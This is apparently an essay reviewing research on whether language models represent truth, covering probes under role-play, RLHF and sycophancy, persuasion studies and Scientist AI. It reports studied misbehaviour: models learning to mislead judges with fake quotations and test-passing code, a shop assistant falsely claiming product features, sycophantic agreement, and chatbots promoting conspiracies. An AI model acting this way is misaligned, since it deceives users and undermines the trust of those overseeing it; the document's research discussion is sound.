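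In their second experiment, Joshi and colleagues used made-up arithmetic in which every operator had two possible meanings. Combining 3 and 2, for example, might give 5 under one meaning and 1 under the other. For each operator, they picked one meaning at random to be true, then generated equations labelled with the names of fictitious authors, some more truthful than others. They showed a small network how several new authors used three of the operators and tested how well it predicted those authors' use of a fourth.

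When the training text included a group of authors who were truthful about everything, the network predicted that a new author who had been truthful so far would also be truthful about the fourth operator. When each known author was right about some operators and wrong about others, it predicted that the most truthful new author would get the fourth one wrong, as the most similar known author had.

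The network seemed to compute both answers before outputting one. Whichever author's name came first, a linear probe could read the true answer from the network's activations at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation succeeded less than 50% of the time.

This looks like a shared store of answers from which each persona selects, although "true" meant only the meaning that Joshi and colleagues had picked at random. The equations showed that the truthful authors agreed with one another, not that they were right. The three travellers and the wells presented the same problem, since swapping true and false left their reports just as probable. Joshi and colleagues concede that they don't know which features define a truthful persona in real text, or whether those features have much to do with truth.

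### Darwin and the aether

In 1882, Charles Darwin and his contemporaries would have agreed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and a model playing Darwin agrees too. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested whether the model also represents the claim as true while it plays him.

The 15 personas were ten historical people, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each persona had 120 false claims that people of the time believed, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Both groups are false today, so a difference between them should come from the persona.

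They gave Llama 3.3 70B these personas in four ways:

- **Prompting:** a description of the character at the start of the conversation.
- **Examples in the prompt:** up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name.
- **Persona fine-tuning:** training on 300 replies written in character.
- **Character training:** a longer process that trains the model to prefer in-character replies to its usual ones, and then to describe itself as the character.

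For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on bad medical advice. Such training can make a model express harmful views on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

The researchers measured internal change with truth probes, scaling the scores so that 0 was the average for ordinary false statements and 1 the average for true ones. To measure behaviour, they made it look as though the model had already stated a false claim, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim.

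| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | about +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers a narrower set of claims than the other two. The shift of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the 56% and 82% come from false claims on 13 subjects, including those. The +0.12 is approximate because Sturgeon and colleagues describe it in one place as the shift itself and in another as the difference between the persona's false beliefs and the matched claims.

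Prompting and persona fine-tuning were very good at producing the character. The fine-tuned model identified itself as the persona 98% of the time, but it still distinguished the persona's mistakes from the facts. When challenged, it usually withdrew the persona's false beliefs, often while staying in character. It defended 65% of the true claims that the persona would have accepted, 14% of the false claims that the persona would have accepted, and 0.5% of the false claims that the persona would have rejected.

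The character-trained model defended false claims slightly more often than the misaligned model did, but its internal representation of those claims shifted less than half as much. One likely reason is that character training directly rewards staying in character, and a model can learn to keep defending a claim without reclassifying it internally. The bad medical advice used to train the misaligned model contained no historical persona to maintain, yet that model's representation of claims about history shifted more.

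There is also some reason to distrust the probes. Sturgeon and colleagues trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, and after character training the new truth direction was quite different from the original. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.40, compared with 0.82 after persona fine-tuning. The original and new probes may therefore not measure quite the same thing. The persona's false beliefs also scored 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, which implies that they started at about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods. The probe probably responds partly to how plausible a claim sounds.

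The internal and behavioural measures are related, but not closely. Among persona-fine-tuned models, the defence rate rose from about 7% for claims with fairly low probe scores to 27% for claims with fairly high ones. Character training also made the model 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths that the persona's era had rejected. The retrained probes showed a matching internal change, but the original probe did not.

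Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. Marks and colleagues explain misalignment as a change of character too. On their account, bad medical advice in the training data gives the model evidence that the assistant is malicious or sarcastic, so the model starts to play that character.

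These explanations may be compatible. A prompt told the model that it was Darwin, whereas the medical training changed the model's default character, which it plays when no prompt assigns one. If the explanations are compatible, the representation of truth may depend most on that default character. Nobody has tested this by giving the same false claims to a model prompted to play a character and a model whose default character has been changed by training.

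### What came before

A truth probe can respond to context even if the model has a single account of the world. For example, someone who learns that four children are playing in water should think it more likely that the children are wet. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) used pairs of statements like this, as well as science questions, to test how probes respond to the text before a claim.

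In one test on Llama 2 7B, a probe gave the answer to a science question an average probability of 0.86 after statements that supported it, 0.16 after statements that contradicted it, and 0.50 without either. In a larger Llama 2 model, shifting the supporting statements' activations in the "false" direction lowered the probability of the conclusion by about ten percentage points. The model therefore seems to use this direction when it draws conclusions.

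The probes also reacted to text that should have made no difference. When probes were trained on claims without context, unrelated statements and strings of random characters often changed their scores about as much as relevant statements did. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports, by contrast, that relevant context usually has a larger effect than random context. It also finds that context generally widens the separation between true and false statements.

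Schouten and colleagues also labelled some of the supporting statements as incorrect. A model would use these labels only if it relied on the speaker's word over its own assessment of the statements. They found that the labels affected the later layers of the post-trained version of OLMo, an open model, more than those of the base version. Post-training may therefore make a model more likely to treat what someone has just said as true, even when this conflicts with what it learned earlier.

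### When the conversation changes the answer

The signal for truth can reverse in a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They supplied both "Yes" and "No" as answers to factual questions and trained a probe to identify the right one. After they told the model that it was opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers, the probe began to classify false answers as true.

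This might only have meant that the probe had learned to detect which answer the model was supposed to give. So Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to rely on a signal that tracked the facts in both. They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

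The new probe still classified basic science correctly, but its classifications reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. After the chakra conversation, Gemma's accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on basic facts and from 78% to zero on questions about chakras.

In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the signal moved back and forth as the speaker changed. It hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and only somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model. So the size of the shift depended on whether the model appeared to have made the claims itself or had only told a story containing them. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits role-play better than a change in what the model believes.

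They tested only a few conversations and did not establish how the change happens. The chakra result is easier to interpret than the one about consciousness, because it is debatable which answer about a model's consciousness is factual. The change was smaller in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and slight in a 4-billion-parameter one, so a larger model may not have a steadier representation of truth.

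*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes a related test in which researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers counted its true statements as lies because the user expected falsehoods. On these labels, a probe that tracked the facts would score close to 0, and one that tracked the role would score close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably.

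### One world or many speakers

If a model has a single representation of what is true that underlies all its characters, a good probe for it should give the same result whichever character is speaking. A character's mistakes should also be fairly easy to undo. The personas that Sturgeon and colleagues created by prompting and light fine-tuning are consistent with this, and so are the basic facts whose representation stayed stable in Lampinen's conversations.

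If a model represents truth relative to a speaker, that representation should change when the speaker does, as it did in the argument about consciousness. A probe that works on an assistant's ordinary answers would then be detecting what the assistant persona accepts as true. It would fail when the model played another character, or when training changed the assistant.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile completely. Sturgeon and colleagues usually placed each claim in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues measured the model's own reply, where the role should matter more. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the claims in the model's replies. They also created their personas with a description or a short course of training, whereas Lampinen and colleagues used conversations that built up a position on the same subject as the questions. Differences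 between Gemma and Llama may also be part of the explanation.

Other evidence suggests that models represent a character's beliefs and the facts at the same time. In one of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 continued a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum but has never seen this done. It wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, then added that this is wrong and explained why. Schouten and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zhu, Zhang and Wang, which found that linear probes could decode both what a story's main character believes and what is true in the story.

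Narrators in millions of unrelated texts agree about how objects fall, so it makes sense for a model that predicts all these texts to store the physics once rather than separately for each narrator. A defender of the relative view can reply that a narrator is just another speaker, whom readers happen to believe. That is a fair point about a single story, but it is less convincing when so many narrators agree.

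It therefore seems most likely that models share most stored facts between characters, but that the signal that marks a claim as true depends partly on who is speaking.

A sharper test would be to have the model write a story in which a character who believes in the aether runs an experiment that could detect it. If the model uses one account of what is true for all speakers, the experiment should find no aether, to the character's surprise. If it uses a separate account for each speaker, the experiment should detect the aether, at least when that character is telling the story.

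## Does training a model to answer well make it aim at truth?

A base model will continue a house seller's advertisement as readily as a villager's advice, so there is little point in asking what the model itself is trying to do. Post-training changes this by rewarding some answers and making them more common, which gives the assistant's speech something like an aim. That aim could be to tell the truth, but it could also be to please or persuade people.

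### Rewarding what people prefer

A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers have the model write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. People are too slow to judge every answer that training requires, so the developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. In the standard version, the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer the first answer:

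$$P(y\text{ preferred to }y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, while keeping it fairly close to the model they started with.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this last step. It gives each answer a probability of

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

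where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the answer's probability before this training and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose a user says he has arthritis because he cracks his knuckles. At first, 30% of the model's answers agree with him and 70% correct him. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, perhaps because it sounds kinder. The difference in score is then $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^\beta$.

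| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Share of answers that agree, if 60% of ratings favour agreement | The same share, if 60% of ratings favour the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.7% |

When 60% of writers make a mistake, the best predictor from pretraining makes it 60% of the time. Training on human ratings can lead a model to make the mistake nearly every time if raters prefer it 60% of the time, or almost never if they prefer the correction 60% of the time. Ratings can therefore greatly improve accuracy when people recognise the right answer.

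Agreeing with a user who is wrong is called sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might reward it because the agreeable answer feels more supportive, or because the rater shares the user's misconception. If the second reason is important, they expect sycophancy to be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

To see how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions, including some from TruthfulQA, and added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and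 fell on the others.

These reward models favoured the truth more often than not, but a user who holds a false belief cannot tell whether his question is among the 30–40% for which they did not.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops this training from increasing sycophancy while otherwise changing its result as little as possible. But someone has to know that the belief is false, so developers could use the penalty for a known misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but not for a mistake that they and their raters share.

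### When the judge can't see the evidence

Raters are easiest to mislead when they can't tell which answer is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They could see the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens it was too long to read properly in three minutes.

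The models became hardly any more accurate, but people accepted more of their wrong answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

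After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including fake quotations full of statistics. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests people thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

The reading experiment had a serious problem, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage. Training could therefore still reward convincing answers but had no good way to reward correct ones.

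Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but showed the full passage to both the model and its judge. They also used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full text accounted for most of the improvement. They did not repeat the part with human judges or test the other reward model.

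Wen's figures are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary post-training misleads people. But the two studies together suggest that it might do so when the judge can't see the evidence. Training on preferences made the model more accurate when the judge could see the evidence, but barely improved its accuracy when the judge couldn't. Many real questions are more like the second case. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous can judge whether the reply is clear and reassuring, but probably not whether it is right.

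### A shop assistant trained on satisfaction

In the reading experiment, the model often lacked the information it needed. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case where the model had information that the user lacked. In a simulated shop, customers wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could see only the prices, while the assistant had a table of product details. For the cheapest of three products, Liang and colleagues varied whether the table listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or left it out.

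They tested Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction.

| What the assistant's table said | How often it claimed the product had the feature, before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to claim the feature when it was present as when it was absent. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely. If half the products have the feature, the claim raises a customer's probability that a product has it from 0.5 to 0.88 before training, but only to 0.59 after. The assistant had resembled the tester in the earlier drug example, but training made it much more like the advertiser.

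The assistant's bad news was still informative after training. It said the feature was missing in 25.8% of cases where it was missing, and in only 1.2% of cases where it was present. A customer should therefore believe the assistant when it says a product lacks the feature, much as the doctor could believe the representative who said "few".

The model did not seem to have lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave in multiple-choice questions about the same products, then measured how closely its claims followed them. Their Bullshit Index is

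$$\text{BI}=1-|r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between what the model believes and what it claims. A model that always says what it believes scores near 0. So does one that always says the opposite, because a liar's claims also depend on the facts as he sees them. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1. The training raised the index by 0.285.

It also produced more misleading statements that were literally true, such as praise for a fund's past returns that leaves out the risk. These became 57.8% more common in the shop and harmed customers' choices more than before. They increased by only 7.9% in a broader test with 2,400 scenarios. A language model classified the statements, and when Liang and colleagues asked people to classify them, the people rarely agreed with one another. The claims about product features are firmer evidence because the researchers could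 compare them with the table.

The models were small, and the reward was unusually narrow. The result also depends partly on when people rate the assistant, because a customer who did so after unpacking the television would have marked it down for a false promise. But many chatbot users rate an answer immediately, and some never find out whether it was right.

### Does the truth persuade better?

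A chatbot trained to change people's minds might have to learn what is true, since true claims are easier to support. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of what makes chatbots persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models that were trying to persuade them. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that about 81% were accurate.

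The most effective strategy was to present a lot of facts and evidence. Models instructed to do this moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. But the instruction also made models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o followed it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it followed other instructions.

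Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose the replies of openly available models increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. But when they trained the same models to imitate persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points while persuasiveness hardly changed.

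Models became more persuasive by making more claims, and it doesn't seem to have helped that some were false. Telling a model to make up information produced more false claims but no significant increase in persuasion. A model that keeps adding claims may run out of accurate ones. With the most persuasive combination of methods, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. A listener would therefore hear about 15 accurate claims instead of five, but also six or seven inaccurate ones instead of one.

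In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which seemed to show that truth has an advantage in persuasion. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), Costello's team partly credited the model's familiarity with obscure versions of each theory and with the counterarguments. But a good debater can do well on either side, and the result did not show how persuasive the chatbot would have been if it had argued for the conspiracy theories.

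Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. A fact-checking model later rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
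|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, the falsehoods persuaded people about as well as the truth did. People who talked to the first chatbot even rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them. Two results suggest that the truth had some advantage. Arguments against a theory changed the minds of 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favor, and a later conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed their effect.

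A model rewarded for changing people's minds would therefore have received about as much reward for promoting false beliefs as for promoting true ones. This becomes a bigger concern as models become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with elite debaters, including four world champions.

Instructing the model to be accurate reduced the effect of its arguments for a conspiracy by about two-thirds, while its arguments against remained almost as effective. The share of plainly false claims in favour of the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, so the model must have been fairly good at recognising which of its claims were false, but had used them anyway before it was told to be accurate. Mostly accurate claims still moved people nearly five points towards theories that were mostly false, which a careful choice of true facts can easily do. Refusing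 the task is a stronger safeguard, and GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost always refused.

### Answers that a program can check

Some rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a developer can have a model make eight attempts at a programming problem and run each one. If two pass the tests, training makes the model more likely to write programs like those two, even if their method is unpopular or nobody has written it down before. A mistake that most programmers make earns no reward if it causes the program to fail.

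Mathematical proofs can be checked even more strictly. Lean is a language for writing them in enough detail for a program to verify every step, so a proof with a gap fails, however well it reads. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

A model can be rewarded for wrong answers if the check behind the reward is too weak. Wen's programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, although the full sets had 34 tests on average. It learned to write programs that passed simple tests but were still wrong. Shapira and colleagues regard this kind of failure as a mistake in specifying the reward, which developers can fix by writing better tests. But a reward based on human ratings may be working as designed when it favours wrong answers that please raters.

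A result from November 2026 shows how far a model can go beyond what people have written. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with $n$ rows and columns takes about $n^3$ operations by the method taught at school. Over decades, mathematicians lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected the best possible exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), describes an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, with the exponent formalised in Lean. Ignoring constant factors, that means about a billion operations instead of a trillion for tables with 10,000 rows.

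A model that copied the textbooks would have given Strassen's method, with its 49 multiplications. The new method hadn't been published, but it followed from published rules of algebra, and anyone could check it by multiplying out the formulas, without measuring anything. A system trained on text is therefore not limited to the truths that the writers of that text knew.

Most questions have no such check. Lean can verify what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether the water in a particular well is clean. A laboratory can test the water, and a clinical trial can test a drug, but a trial may take years, which is far too slow for rewarding millions of practice answers. Forecasts can be scored only after the event. There may never be a decisive test of what a dead politician intended, whether a witness was lying or which of two policies is fairer.

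Some rewards that look objective also depend on what somebody wrote. A program can mark a history or biology quiz, but only by comparing the answers with a key. With a biology key from 1950, a model would have earned reward for saying that humans have 48 chromosomes, when they have 46. Even when the key is right, rewarding correct answers does not guarantee honesty.

### Bullshit, lies and mistakes

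People often call chatbots liars or bullshitters. Hicks, Humphries and Slater defend the label "bullshitters" in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). As Liang and colleagues summarise it, the paper distinguishes soft bullshit, which is indifferent to the truth, from hard bullshit, which is also meant to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do.

"Soft bullshit" fairly describes the pretraining loss, which ignores truth, but it fits some assistants less well. Before its extra training, the model in the simulated shop usually claimed a feature when it was present and seldom when it was absent. After that training, its claims depended much less on the facts. If indifference to truth depends on how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs, it varies between models, and training can increase or reduce it.

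Hard bullshit and lying seem to require an intention. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu don't think a chatbot has beliefs of its own, so they attribute the intention to the people who design it. Liang and colleagues treat the model as an agent whose effective intention is whatever outcome its behaviour favours. Jones and Bergen define deception without requiring an intention, as influencing people in a way that gives them false beliefs. They call it strategic when a system could give a true answer but gives a false one in response to a reward or an instruction.

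The distinction between mistakes and strategic falsehoods matters for accuracy because they need different remedies. More facts may correct a mistake, but they won't help if the model has the right answer and training rewards the wrong one. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that the two also work differently inside a model. They told Llama-3.1-8B to lie in answer to questions it could normally get right, then switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, which move information between tokens. This reduced its false answers to about the level of its ordinary mistakes. The researchers had asked for these lies, so the same heads may not be responsible when a model misleads someone because its training rewarded that.

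### Can a model assert anything?

Some philosophers think a language model can't lie because it can't say anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, start from ambiguous sentences. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and her intention settles which. They argue that the meaning of all words depends on speakers' intentions in this way, since the same sounds could have meant anything. They conclude that models' outputs have no meaning because models have no such intentions.

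Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever disagree, proposing that a word in a model's output can refer to the main causal source of the information the model received about that word in training. "Aristotle" can then refer to Aristotle because he is ultimately responsible for most of what people have written using his name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has a single vector, or list of numbers, for the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. If a famous boxer were the main source for that name, it would refer to him even in a reply about another Muhammad's credit score. This objection is weaker than it looks because each layer of the model adjusts those numbers to fit the context, so the two Muhammads need not have the same representation.

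Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier. A photocopy of a book has meaning although the machine intends nothing, and a model's output might likewise inherit meaning from the text it learned from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves what an author meant, whereas a model produces new sentences. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but different meanings. If its texts looked exactly like ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights. As with the earlier example of two worlds with identical libraries, the weakness is that people who meant different things would hardly write the same books.

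On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, the reader supplies the meaning of a chatbot's answer, much as she might read words into a trail left by an ant. Even if this is right, chatbots can still be accurate, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge from them. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, the reader takes it to be about the animal and learns something true. Whatever we decide about meaning, a good chatbot answers her questions correctly far more often than an ant's trail would.

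Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that models can't make assertions because they aren't cooperative speakers. A cooperative speaker in Grice's sense takes the listener's goal into account and acts accordingly, which Almotahari regards as a kind of respect. If someone shows us this respect in a joint activity, we owe them respect in return, because otherwise we are taking advantage of them. We don't owe language models this respect, so they can't be showing it to us and aren't cooperating. Since people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating, Almotahari concludes that models don't make assertions.

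Defenders of machine assertion, including Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, argue that airport passengers learn about a delay in the same way whether a person or a computer announces it, so both announcements should count as assertions. Almotahari suggests that a model may be more like a reliable clock, from which we can learn the time although it doesn't tell us anything in the sense that a person does. He also admits that his narrow use of "assertion" is partly a choice of terminology.

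Someone who thinks that models do take users' goals into account could also reverse his argument and conclude either that we owe the models some respect or that earning it takes more than this. The part of cooperation that affects accuracy is easier to test. The customers in the simulated shop wanted to know whether a television had a certain feature, and training made the assistant worse at telling them.

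*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (Tiehen, 2026) gives a different reason for denying that models assert things. To assert that it is raining, a speaker must intend to affect what someone believes, which requires understanding how beliefs are caused. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tiehen holds that no system can learn about causes from correlations alone. For example, church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. This correlation arose because droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain, not because the prayers caused the rain.

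A model trained only on those records couldn't determine which explanation was right. But models are also trained on reports of experiments, in which people changed one thing and recorded what happened, and during post-training a model can try something and get a result back. Tiehen acknowledges that other researchers are more optimistic about what models can learn about causes. If Tiehen were right, the problem would affect accuracy as well as assertion, because a system that didn't understand causes would give poor answers about medicines and policies.

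Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, points out that a model could refer to things successfully and still say false things about them. He therefore wants to focus less on reference and more on commitment and accountability. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that models can follow the rules of a conversation very well but can't be answerable for what they say. A chatbot can apologise for a false statement and withdraw it, but it can't lose its job over the statement, as a surgeon can over a signed report.

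Leighton worries that if people treat a chatbot as responsible for its own words, the companies that build and use it will escape responsibility for the harm it does. Who is held responsible could directly affect accuracy, because those companies decide what to reward in training. For example, an airline that had to honour every refund its chatbot promised would have a strong reason to stop training it on customer satisfaction alone.

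## What would it take for a machine to represent truth itself?

Better rewards can make a chatbot more accurate, but they don't determine what its answers are based on. When it tells someone that a well is clean, it may have worked out the likely state of the water, or only what people tend to say about wells like that one. The two methods usually give the same answer, but they differ when most people are wrong.

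### What would count as a belief?

Economists can find out how strongly a person believes a claim by paying them to state its probability. A person who answers $x$ receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. Someone who thinks the claim is 70% likely can expect 79 cents for answering 0.7 but only 70 cents for answering 1, so exaggerating lowers their expected payment.

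This method fails with language models, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore proposes looking inside the model, where researchers can read and change every number, for something that functions as a belief. The paper sets four standards for it: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A model can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

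Accuracy means being right about things the model should know. One reason to credit a model with beliefs is that true beliefs would help explain its good performance. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled claims, which excludes many of the questions people most want answered, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins. Settled claims also tend to be widely accepted, so a model may score well by representing what is accepted rather than what is true, a problem that also affects truth probes.

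A model's beliefs should also be coherent. If it represents "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negation of either as false. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model shouldn't give "even" and "odd" a probability of 0.9 each. Coherence alone isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs, because a representation of what most Westerners believe may be fairly coherent too.

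Uniformity requires that researchers can read the representation the same way whatever the subject. A model could track truth in one way for cities and another for plants, and in some sense it would still have beliefs. But a probe trained on cities would then reveal nothing about the model's beliefs on plants. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, and say that better tools might find uniformity where simple probes don't.

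Finally, the model should use the representation to decide what to output. In one example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then chooses the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Use is harder to test in general. True beliefs help liars as well as honest speakers, so researchers need to know what a model is trying to do before they can predict how a changed belief should affect its behaviour.

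Behaviour alone gives some evidence of whether a model uses what it represents. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a single belief from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. One test predicted a model's decisions from its answers to questions about probability. For highly capable models, the inferred belief accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the other responses, while weaker models' responses fit it only loosely. Capable models therefore seem to act on fairly consistent estimates, but these could be estimates of the facts or of common opinion.

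A model trained on a library from 1950 could do well on all four standards and still represent human cells as having 48 chromosomes. It would have a belief, but the belief would be false, and nothing in the library could correct it. Representing truth therefore seems to require two further things.

A representation of truth should help explain why people say what they say. A villager calls the well clean partly because it is clean, while the house seller calls it clean because he wants a buyer. A system that distinguished these causes could predict both speakers without trusting them equally. The representation should also be constrained by anchors, such as direct observations, because comparing speakers can't show which of two opposite readings is right. For example, a few clear photographs of 46 chromosomes should be able to outweigh many textbooks that give a different number.

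### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for building such a system is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. Its central component is a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05. A language model given the same sentence would compute how likely those words are to appear in a text.

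*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the Predictor, starting with a program that rewrites every source as a set of records. Most become communication acts, which record that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time and place. For example, the dataset might record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. This record is true, although the society's claim is false. Even "Hello!" can be turned into a true record by including who said it.

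The program uses a different form, called factual syntax, for direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven statements. The system can also use factual syntax for a hypothesis, such as "The well is clean", even if no one has established it. The hypothesis is then an unknown, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability.

A second network, the Explainer, proposes possible causes for the records. If author A wrote X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes, and it can add others, such as "A has something to sell". The Predictor gives each possible cause a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well they explain the records. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a product is safe. The dataset records the claim, and the Predictor has to judge the product's safety separately, using all the evidence.

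The target of the training is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from applying Bayes' rule to all the records. It can be written as

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

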